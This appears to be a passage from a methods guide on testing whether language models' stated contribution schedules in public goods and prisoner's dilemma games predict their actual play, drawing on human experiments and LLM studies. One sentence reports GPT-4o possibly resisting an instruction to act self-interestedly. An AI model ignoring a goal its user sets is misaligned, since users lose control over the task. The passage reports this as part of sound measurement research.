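Control questions come first because they take little effort to run and have definite answers. Wang and colleagues included a worked payoff calculation in their public goods prompt, and a control question can use the same calculation with new numbers. The questions here use the standard game.

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| You put in 0 and the others put in 10 each. How many tokens does each player end with? | You have 32 and the others have 22 |
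| You put in 12 and the others put in 8, 10 and 20. How many do you end with? | 28 |
| You put in one more token. What happens to your tokens, and to the group's total? | You lose 0.6 and the group gains 0.6 |
| Does the amount that leaves you with the most tokens depend on what the others put in? | No, it is always 0 |

The last question is the most useful, since many people who had passed a quiz still got it wrong. The researcher should ask these questions in separate conversations, because answering them could change how the model fills in the table. To check whether it does, the researcher could also collect a few schedules after the questions.

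A model may answer questions about a game correctly but not use that information when it plays. De Melo and colleagues tested this with a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, and their explanations often mentioned matching the partner. A model that tends to match its partner could produce a rising contribution schedule without considering the payoffs. The three newer models cooperated every time. They also did better than the older models when the researchers reduced their reasoning, so more reasoning probably isn't the only cause of the improvement.

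### Schedules with an assigned goal

A stronger test gives the model a goal and has it fill in the whole table. Each goal has one correct schedule, so any entry that differs from it is an error. Each test also needs a second version with a different correct schedule, because a model could pass the first by filling in the schedule it usually gives.

| Added instruction | Correct schedule | Second version | Correct schedule there |
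|---|---|---|---|
| "Choose the amount that leaves you with the most tokens." | 0 on every line | A return of 3 | 20 on every line |
| "Choose the amount that leaves the four players with the most tokens in total." | 20 on every line | A return of 0.2 | 0 on every line |
| "Put in the same amount as the others' average." | The diagonal, from 0 to 20 | Each line states what the others kept | 20 minus the number shown |

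A model that has learned that free riding is the textbook answer would pass the first test in the standard game but fail at a return of 3. A model that assumes contributing always helps the group would fail at a return of 0.2, where a contributed token earns the group only 0.8. One that only copies the number on each line would fail the third pair.

With 12 wordings and two repetitions of each, the six versions take 144 calls per model. The researcher should report the share of wrong entries and the average slope for each version, because errors can follow a pattern. If a model told to maximise its own tokens still produces a slope of 0.3, a slope of 0.4 without any instruction is weak evidence of conditional cooperation.

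A reasonable rule is to interpret the uninstructed schedule only if at least 95% of entries are correct in every version and each average slope is within 0.05 of the right value. If the remaining 5% of entries were random, they would lower an exact matcher's slope from 1 to 0.95, which is too little to change the agent's type. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so the researcher should choose them before collecting the data.

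A model can fail because it is unwilling rather than unable. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, it still cooperated with every partner that had cooperated. It may have misunderstood the payoffs or resisted the instruction. To distinguish these, the researcher can ask which contribution would leave a player with the most tokens, without asking the model to choose it. A model that answers 0 but enters 10 understands the game and isn't following the goal.

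Passing the test shows that the model can connect payoffs to contributions when an instruction points it towards them, but the model may not do so when it has no goal. The controls for copying and for partners that gain nothing are still necessary.

### Comparing models of different capability

Researchers may also want to know whether models with steeper slopes behave differently elsewhere, for example by cooperating more in a second game. More capable models might have both steeper slopes and higher cooperation, which would create a correlation even if neither affected the other. A partial correlation estimates what remains after adjusting for capability:

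adjusted r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

Here 1 is the slope, 2 is cooperation in the second game, and 3 is a capability score. Suppose that, across 12 models, the slope and cooperation correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with capability at 0.7.

| Correlation between slope and cooperation | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 0.60 | 0.04 to 0.87 |
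| Adjusted for capability | 0.22 | −0.44 to 0.72 |

Both figures belong in the results. The drop from 0.60 to 0.22 suggests that capability accounts for much of the link, but the second interval is wide enough to include both a strong remaining correlation and a negative one.

If developers train their most capable models to be more cooperative, adjusting for capability will also remove part of the real difference in disposition to cooperate. If the capability score is noisy, some of capability's effect will remain in the result. Error rates from the comprehension tests are the most relevant score, but they will hardly vary among models that have passed. A general benchmark index varies more but also measures skills that aren't needed to fill in the table.

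The confidence intervals above assume 12 independent models, which is optimistic. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning did. Four of Anthropic's larger models cooperated at rates between 69.0% and 71.5%, so together they add little more information than one would. If the 12 models from four developers amount to only four independent cases, the interval for the unadjusted correlation runs from −0.85 to 0.99. The adjusted interval can't be calculated in that case because its formula would divide by zero.

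Affonso's nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, while the other 16 models also played against each other. Part of the gap between stronger and weaker models could therefore come from the difference in opponents.

With so few independent cases, showing every model's slope, error rate and developer is better than relying on one correlation. The researcher can also recalculate the correlation leaving out one developer at a time. Comparisons within a model family are more informative about capability, especially when the same model answers with reasoning switched on and off, because its developer and most of its training stay the same.

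## Whether the schedule predicts what the agent does in play

An agent that understands the task may still depart from its schedule when it plays with real partners, because it has to guess what they will give before it contributes. Economists have compared people's stated responses with their actual ones since the 1990s, but hardly anyone has done this with language models.

### People's schedules and people's play

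*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviewed 29 comparisons of the two methods across many kinds of games. Sixteen found no difference, four found a clear one, and nine gave mixed results. In a two-stage public goods experiment, people who stated their second contribution in advance gave 23% of their tokens on average, the same share as people who first saw what their group had given.

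The methods differed most on punishment. In one game where punishing was cheap, 42% of players punished a selfish move they had just seen, but nobody did so when stating a response in advance. Giving nothing to a group of free riders is a mild form of punishment, so when others contribute little, people might give less in play than they entered in their tables.

The largest experiment so far suggests the opposite. In *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), more than 8,000 people played a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small bargaining game online. Second movers rewarded cooperation about equally often under both methods, but they rewarded defection less often when they stated their responses to both moves in advance. The researchers interpret this as people making fewer mistakes. If the same holds for contribution tables, people's contributions will rise somewhat less steeply with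 others' contributions in play than in their tables.

Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, object that the two methods are equivalent only if players care only about money. A decision on one line may change how a player feels about another. For example, someone who enters large contributions on lines that are unlikely to count may feel generous enough to enter zeros elsewhere, which they can't do when responding directly.

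Many of these comparisons are between the averages of different groups of people, which can agree even if individuals don't do what they said. In *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) had the same people use both the strategy method and direct responses. Those with rising schedules also cooperated conditionally in their direct responses, and free riders contributed less than everyone else. Most of the inconsistent behaviour came early in the experiment, and people were more consistent in the late rounds of the repeated game and in a one-shot game.

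### Adding what people expect

To predict a contribution in ordinary play, a researcher needs to know both the player's schedule and what the player expects the others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, collected both from 140 students in Zurich. The students filled in the standard table and played ten rounds in groups of four that the experimenters reshuffled every round. In each round they estimated the other three players' average contribution and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

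The prediction for each round was the student's own table entry at the stated belief. Someone who had entered 4 next to an average of 10, and who now expected an average of 10, should have given 4. The equation that best fitted the actual contributions was:

contribution = −0.47 + 0.24 × (table entry at the belief) + 0.67 × (belief)

If the tables had predicted perfectly, the first weight would have been 1 and the second 0. But people gave more in play than their tables predicted. The student in the example would typically have given about 7 tokens, between the 4 in the table and a full match.

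Part of the gap came from the 10% of students whose schedules fitted none of the usual types. Without them, the weight on the table entry rose to 0.44 and the weight on the belief fell to 0.55. The tables also predicted better over time. In the last five rounds, again without those students, the weights were 0.61 on the table entry and 0.38 on the belief. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that people may give extra at first, hoping to raise everyone's expectations.

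The schedule moderately predicts how an individual plays. The slope of a student's schedule had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the slope of their contributions against their beliefs during play. It made little difference whether students filled in the schedule before or after the ten rounds.

The schedules did much better at predicting what happened to whole groups. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell steadily, as they usually do in repeated public goods games. To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter first estimated how beliefs changed from one round to the next:

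new belief = 0.118 + 0.569 × (old belief) + 0.415 × (what the others just gave)

They then simulated the experiment. When every simulated player gave what they believed the others would give, contributions stayed at about 8, so the way people formed beliefs could not explain the decline. When the players used the students' real schedules, contributions fell almost exactly as they had in the laboratory. Replacing the schedules with a single average one changed little until the last few rounds. Contributions declined mainly because most people give a bit less than they expect from others, and free riders only made the decline faster.

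### How a schedule turns into a path

A simplified version of this simulation needs only a line of algebra. Suppose all four players start with the same contribution, and each then gives a + b × (what the others gave on average in the previous round). Here a is the intercept and b the slope. If b is below 1, contributions approach a level at which they stop changing:

settling level = a / (1 − b)

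Contributions approach the level where the schedule, drawn on a graph, crosses the diagonal of exact matching. Their distance from that level shrinks to b times its previous size each round. If the formula gives a level above 20, contributions climb until they reach 20.

| Schedule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8x | 10 | 8 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 + 0.8x | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
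| 5 + 0.8x | 10 | 13 | 18.9 | 20 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.956 + 0.425x (average of the Zurich students) | 10 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The first three schedules have the same slope, but contributions collapse under one, stay constant under another and double under the third. An agent with the schedule 2 + 0.8x is also indistinguishable in play from one that always gives 10. The conditional agent would give only 2 tokens in a group of free riders, but it never meets such a group when it plays with copies of itself.

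The last line falls faster than real contributions did because it is based on the assumption that people expect others to give exactly what they gave last round. People's actual beliefs moved only part of the way toward that amount each round. Contributions in Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations also fell too fast under that assumption.

When agents have different schedules, predictions should come from simulated groups of individual tables rather than from the average table. The earlier mixture of half exact matchers and half free riders has an average schedule of 0.5x, which predicts a collapse in every group. But one group in 16 would consist of four matchers, who would stay wherever they started. In a group with three matchers and one free rider, matchers who start at 10 would lower their contributions by a third each round and give about 0.3 tokens each by round ten.

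### Flat play from a rising schedule

Teo had four copies of each Qwen 2.5 model play ten rounds of the standard game and compared the results with those of 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose at all six sizes, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round.

Teo found rising schedules in the three models he tested with the strategy method, and concludes from this that models can respond to others but don't update that response as the game goes on. Flat contributions alone don't support this conclusion, because an agent can adjust to its partners every round and still give the same amount if its schedule crosses the diagonal at that amount.

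Whether the models' schedules predict their play depends on the intercepts, the amounts the models would give when the others give nothing. Teo does not report these. In the last round, the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave 8.0 tokens on average under neutral wording. At the slopes Teo measured, an intercept between 2.4 and 4.2 tokens would keep its average contribution at that level. An intercept in that range is modest, and there is no obvious reason to rule it out.

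The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters ended at 13.0 and 15.6 tokens, which would require intercepts between about 10 and 12. Random answers could explain much of these seemingly high intercepts. A matcher that makes random errors at rate e has an intercept of 10e and a slope of 1 − e, as worked out earlier, so play settles at 10 tokens however large e is.

Teo asked each model what it would give if the others gave 0, so his data should settle the question. He also includes a prompt that asks a model to predict its partners' next contributions, but he reports no results for it. If those predictions followed what the partners had just done, the models were updating their expectations after all.

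His other evidence concerns planning ahead. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game had exactly ten rounds, and it failed to cut its contributions in an announced final round. Neither result shows whether the model was following its partners' contributions during the game.

### What a group's path can rule out

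An August 2026 benchmark by Bin Tareaf includes the comparison that Teo's study lacks. He ran a simple program based on the Zurich conditional cooperators in the same ten-round public goods game as the language models. The program's contributions fell from 48% to 7% of the endowment, or about 19% per round, which is close to the decline under the 0.8x schedule above. Contributions from a second program, which learned only from its own earnings, fell by just 3 percentage points.

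Of the 11 language models with complete results, only Qwen3-32B contributed less at the end than at the start, as people do. Seven contributed more, and three did not change. Most of the models started at around half the endowment, which is also where people start.

Bin Tareaf did not collect schedules from the models, but if the models responded only to the previous round, the paths limit what their schedules could be. The table converts some of the results into tokens.

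| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 | Schedules that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.0 | 3.0 | Mostly below the diagonal |
| Conditional-cooperator program | 9.6 | 1.4 | Below the diagonal |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.0 | 0.0 | Free riding, or below the diagonal |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.0 | 10.0 | Always 10, exact matching, or any that crosses the diagonal at 10 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | Always 20, exact matching, or any that reaches 20 when the others give 20 |
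| Gemma 2 9B | 10.0 | 19.8 | Above the diagonal between 10 and 20 |

The Gemma result is the most informative. Copies of an exact matcher can't raise one another's contributions, so Gemma's agents may have responded to their partners by giving more than the partners had, which few people do, or they may have drifted upwards for unrelated reasons. Collecting Gemma's schedule would help distinguish these explanations. The two Qwen models that always gave everything could be unconditional cooperators or strict matchers, and only pairing them with a less generous partner would show which.

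A model that reproduces the human decline may still follow different rules. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares nine open models with people in a prisoner's dilemma played on networks. On a grid where 625 agents each had four neighbours, a Llama 4 model came closest to the human results. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people.

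Its responses to its neighbours were much less like people's. On the grid, its cooperation rates typically differed from people's by 24 percentage points when an agent had just defected and by 40 points when it had just cooperated. After defecting, the agents responded to their neighbours in the opposite direction from people. They also varied less from one another, with a standard deviation in individual cooperation rates of 7 points, against 17 for people.

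The researchers picked this model because its average path looked the most human, so some of the agreement on the path comes from the selection. The selection did not favour a model with human rules.

### Stating every response, then playing

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) come closest to fully testing a schedule against play in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. In separate prompts, they asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. The table shows how often each model chose to cooperate.

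| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the model cooperated | Only the partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | About 0% | 54% | About 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

Pal and colleagues then had each model play against every model in the set, including itself. When they told the models in the prompt that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When they told them it would last exactly ten, the only change was that GPT-5 defected in the last round of each game.

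The stated strategies predicted nearly all of this play, but the test was easy because all five prescribe cooperation in every later round once both players have cooperated in the first. The games therefore tested only two columns of the table, and none of the three in which the models differ. GPT-5's last-round defection shows that a strategy stated for a game of "several rounds" can fail to predict play when the agent knows which round is the last.

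Two cooperating copies of Claude would have looked the same as two cooperating copies of GPT-4o until one copy defected by mistake. According to the table, the Claude copy that was defected against would defect in the next round, while the other would return to cooperating. Their positions would then reverse each round, so they would take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points per round. The two copies of GPT-4o would both defect from then on and earn 1 point each per round.

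Longer histories can also change an agent's choice. When Pal and colleagues described the previous two rounds instead of one, Claude no longer always cooperated after mutual cooperation. It defected if its partner had exploited it in the round before the mutual cooperation. A strategy based on a single round would predict the wrong choice there, and agents in play usually see the whole history.

### Why reciprocity measured from play can mislead

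Affonso's index of reciprocity is the difference between a model's cooperation rates after cooperation and after defection. It describes how the model behaved against particular opponents, but it is a flawed measure of the model's disposition because it also depends on the model's own earlier choices.

Claude's strategy in the table is an example. After its partner defects, Claude defects if it cooperated in that round and cooperates if it also defected. When the partner cooperates except for an occasional lapse, Claude is always cooperating when the lapse occurs, so it never cooperates after a defection, and its index is 100 points.

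Against a partner that always defects, the same strategy alternates between cooperating and defecting, so Claude cooperates after half of the partner's defections. If the researcher combines these games with others in which the partner always cooperates, the index is only 50 points, even though Claude is following the same rule against different opponents.

Games between copies can produce a high index without any reciprocity. Suppose half of the prompt wordings make a model cooperate in every round, the other half make it defect in every round, and both copies in a game get the same wording. Across all the games, the model always cooperates after cooperation and never after defection, so the index is 100 points even though neither copy responded to the other.

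Pal and colleagues avoid this by choosing the history themselves. Their prompt states both players' last moves, so a researcher can change the partner's move while keeping the model's own move fixed. Switching the partner's last move from defection to cooperation raises Gemini's cooperation by 100 points if Gemini had cooperated, but lowers it by 40 points if Gemini had defected. A single index would combine these two responses, with weights that depend on the opponents.

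A one-shot contribution schedule includes no history of play, so it may poorly predict repeated play for any agent whose choices depend heavily on its own last move.

### A procedure for testing the prediction

The procedure proposed below is adapted from Fischbacher and Gächter. Gächter and Marino Fages use the same combination of schedules and beliefs, which they call the ABC approach, to explain people's contributions. No one appears to have run the full procedure with a language model.

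The researcher collects the tables and unconditional contributions described earlier, then writes down the predictions before play begins. Fresh copies of the model, which have never seen the table, then play the game. Everything else in the prompt should stay the same, including any stated goal. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost every time, so answers collected without that sentence would not have predicted play with it.

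In the first test, the agent learns what three other players have already given and then makes one contribution, so it doesn't have to guess what they will give. Some of those players should be programs that give 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens, and the prompt should truthfully describe them as programs. The tables need the same description of the partners, since the agent may treat programs differently from other agents. With 12 wordings and two repetitions at each of the five levels, the test takes 120 calls.

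The researcher then compares the schedule's errors with the errors from simply predicting that the agent will always give its average unconditional contribution. In this invented example, the schedule is 0.8x and that average is 8 tokens.

| Others' average | Actual contribution | Schedule predicts | Error | Constant predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
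| 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 15 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 20 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Average error | | | 0.8 | | 4.8 |

The schedule reduces the average error by 83%. Predicting that the agent will match the others exactly gives an average error of 2.0, so the schedule also predicts better than a general tendency to match. The comparison is only useful if the partners' contributions vary, because if all the partners had averaged 10 tokens, the schedule and the constant would have made the same prediction every time.

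The second test is ordinary play over ten rounds, with groups that change every round. The prompt should explain this, because agents that expect to meet the same partners again have a reason to contribute more now to encourage those partners to contribute later. Before each contribution, the researcher copies the conversation, asks the copy what it expects the others to give, and discards the copy. The agent that goes on playing never sees the question, so answering it can't influence the contribution. Twelve sessions of eight agents, split into two groups each round, produce 960 contributions and 960 predictions.

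Each predicted contribution is the table entry for the agent's stated belief. If the belief falls between two entries, the researcher can interpolate, so a belief of 7.5 gives the average of the entries for 7 and 8. Some sessions should include a program that always gives 0 or always gives 20, to keep the agents from settling at one level. Because agents in the same session influence one another, the researcher should calculate one average error per session and compare those 12 averages with the constant prediction's errors.

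Fitting the Zurich equation to the results would show whether a model departs from its schedule in the same direction as people do. The weights on the table entry and the belief can't be estimated separately for an exact matcher, because its table entry always equals its belief. For other agents, a weight near 1 on the table entry and near 0 on the belief would mean that the agent plays almost exactly as its schedule predicts.

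Comparing the two tests helps to show why a schedule predicts badly. If it predicts well in the first test, where the agent knows what the others gave, but badly over ten rounds, the schedule is probably sound and the agent is reacting to something the schedule leaves out, such as the agent's own earlier contributions. The researcher can check this by adding the agent's previous contribution to the equation. If the schedule fails in the first test, the researcher should not use it to predict what the agent will do in a group.
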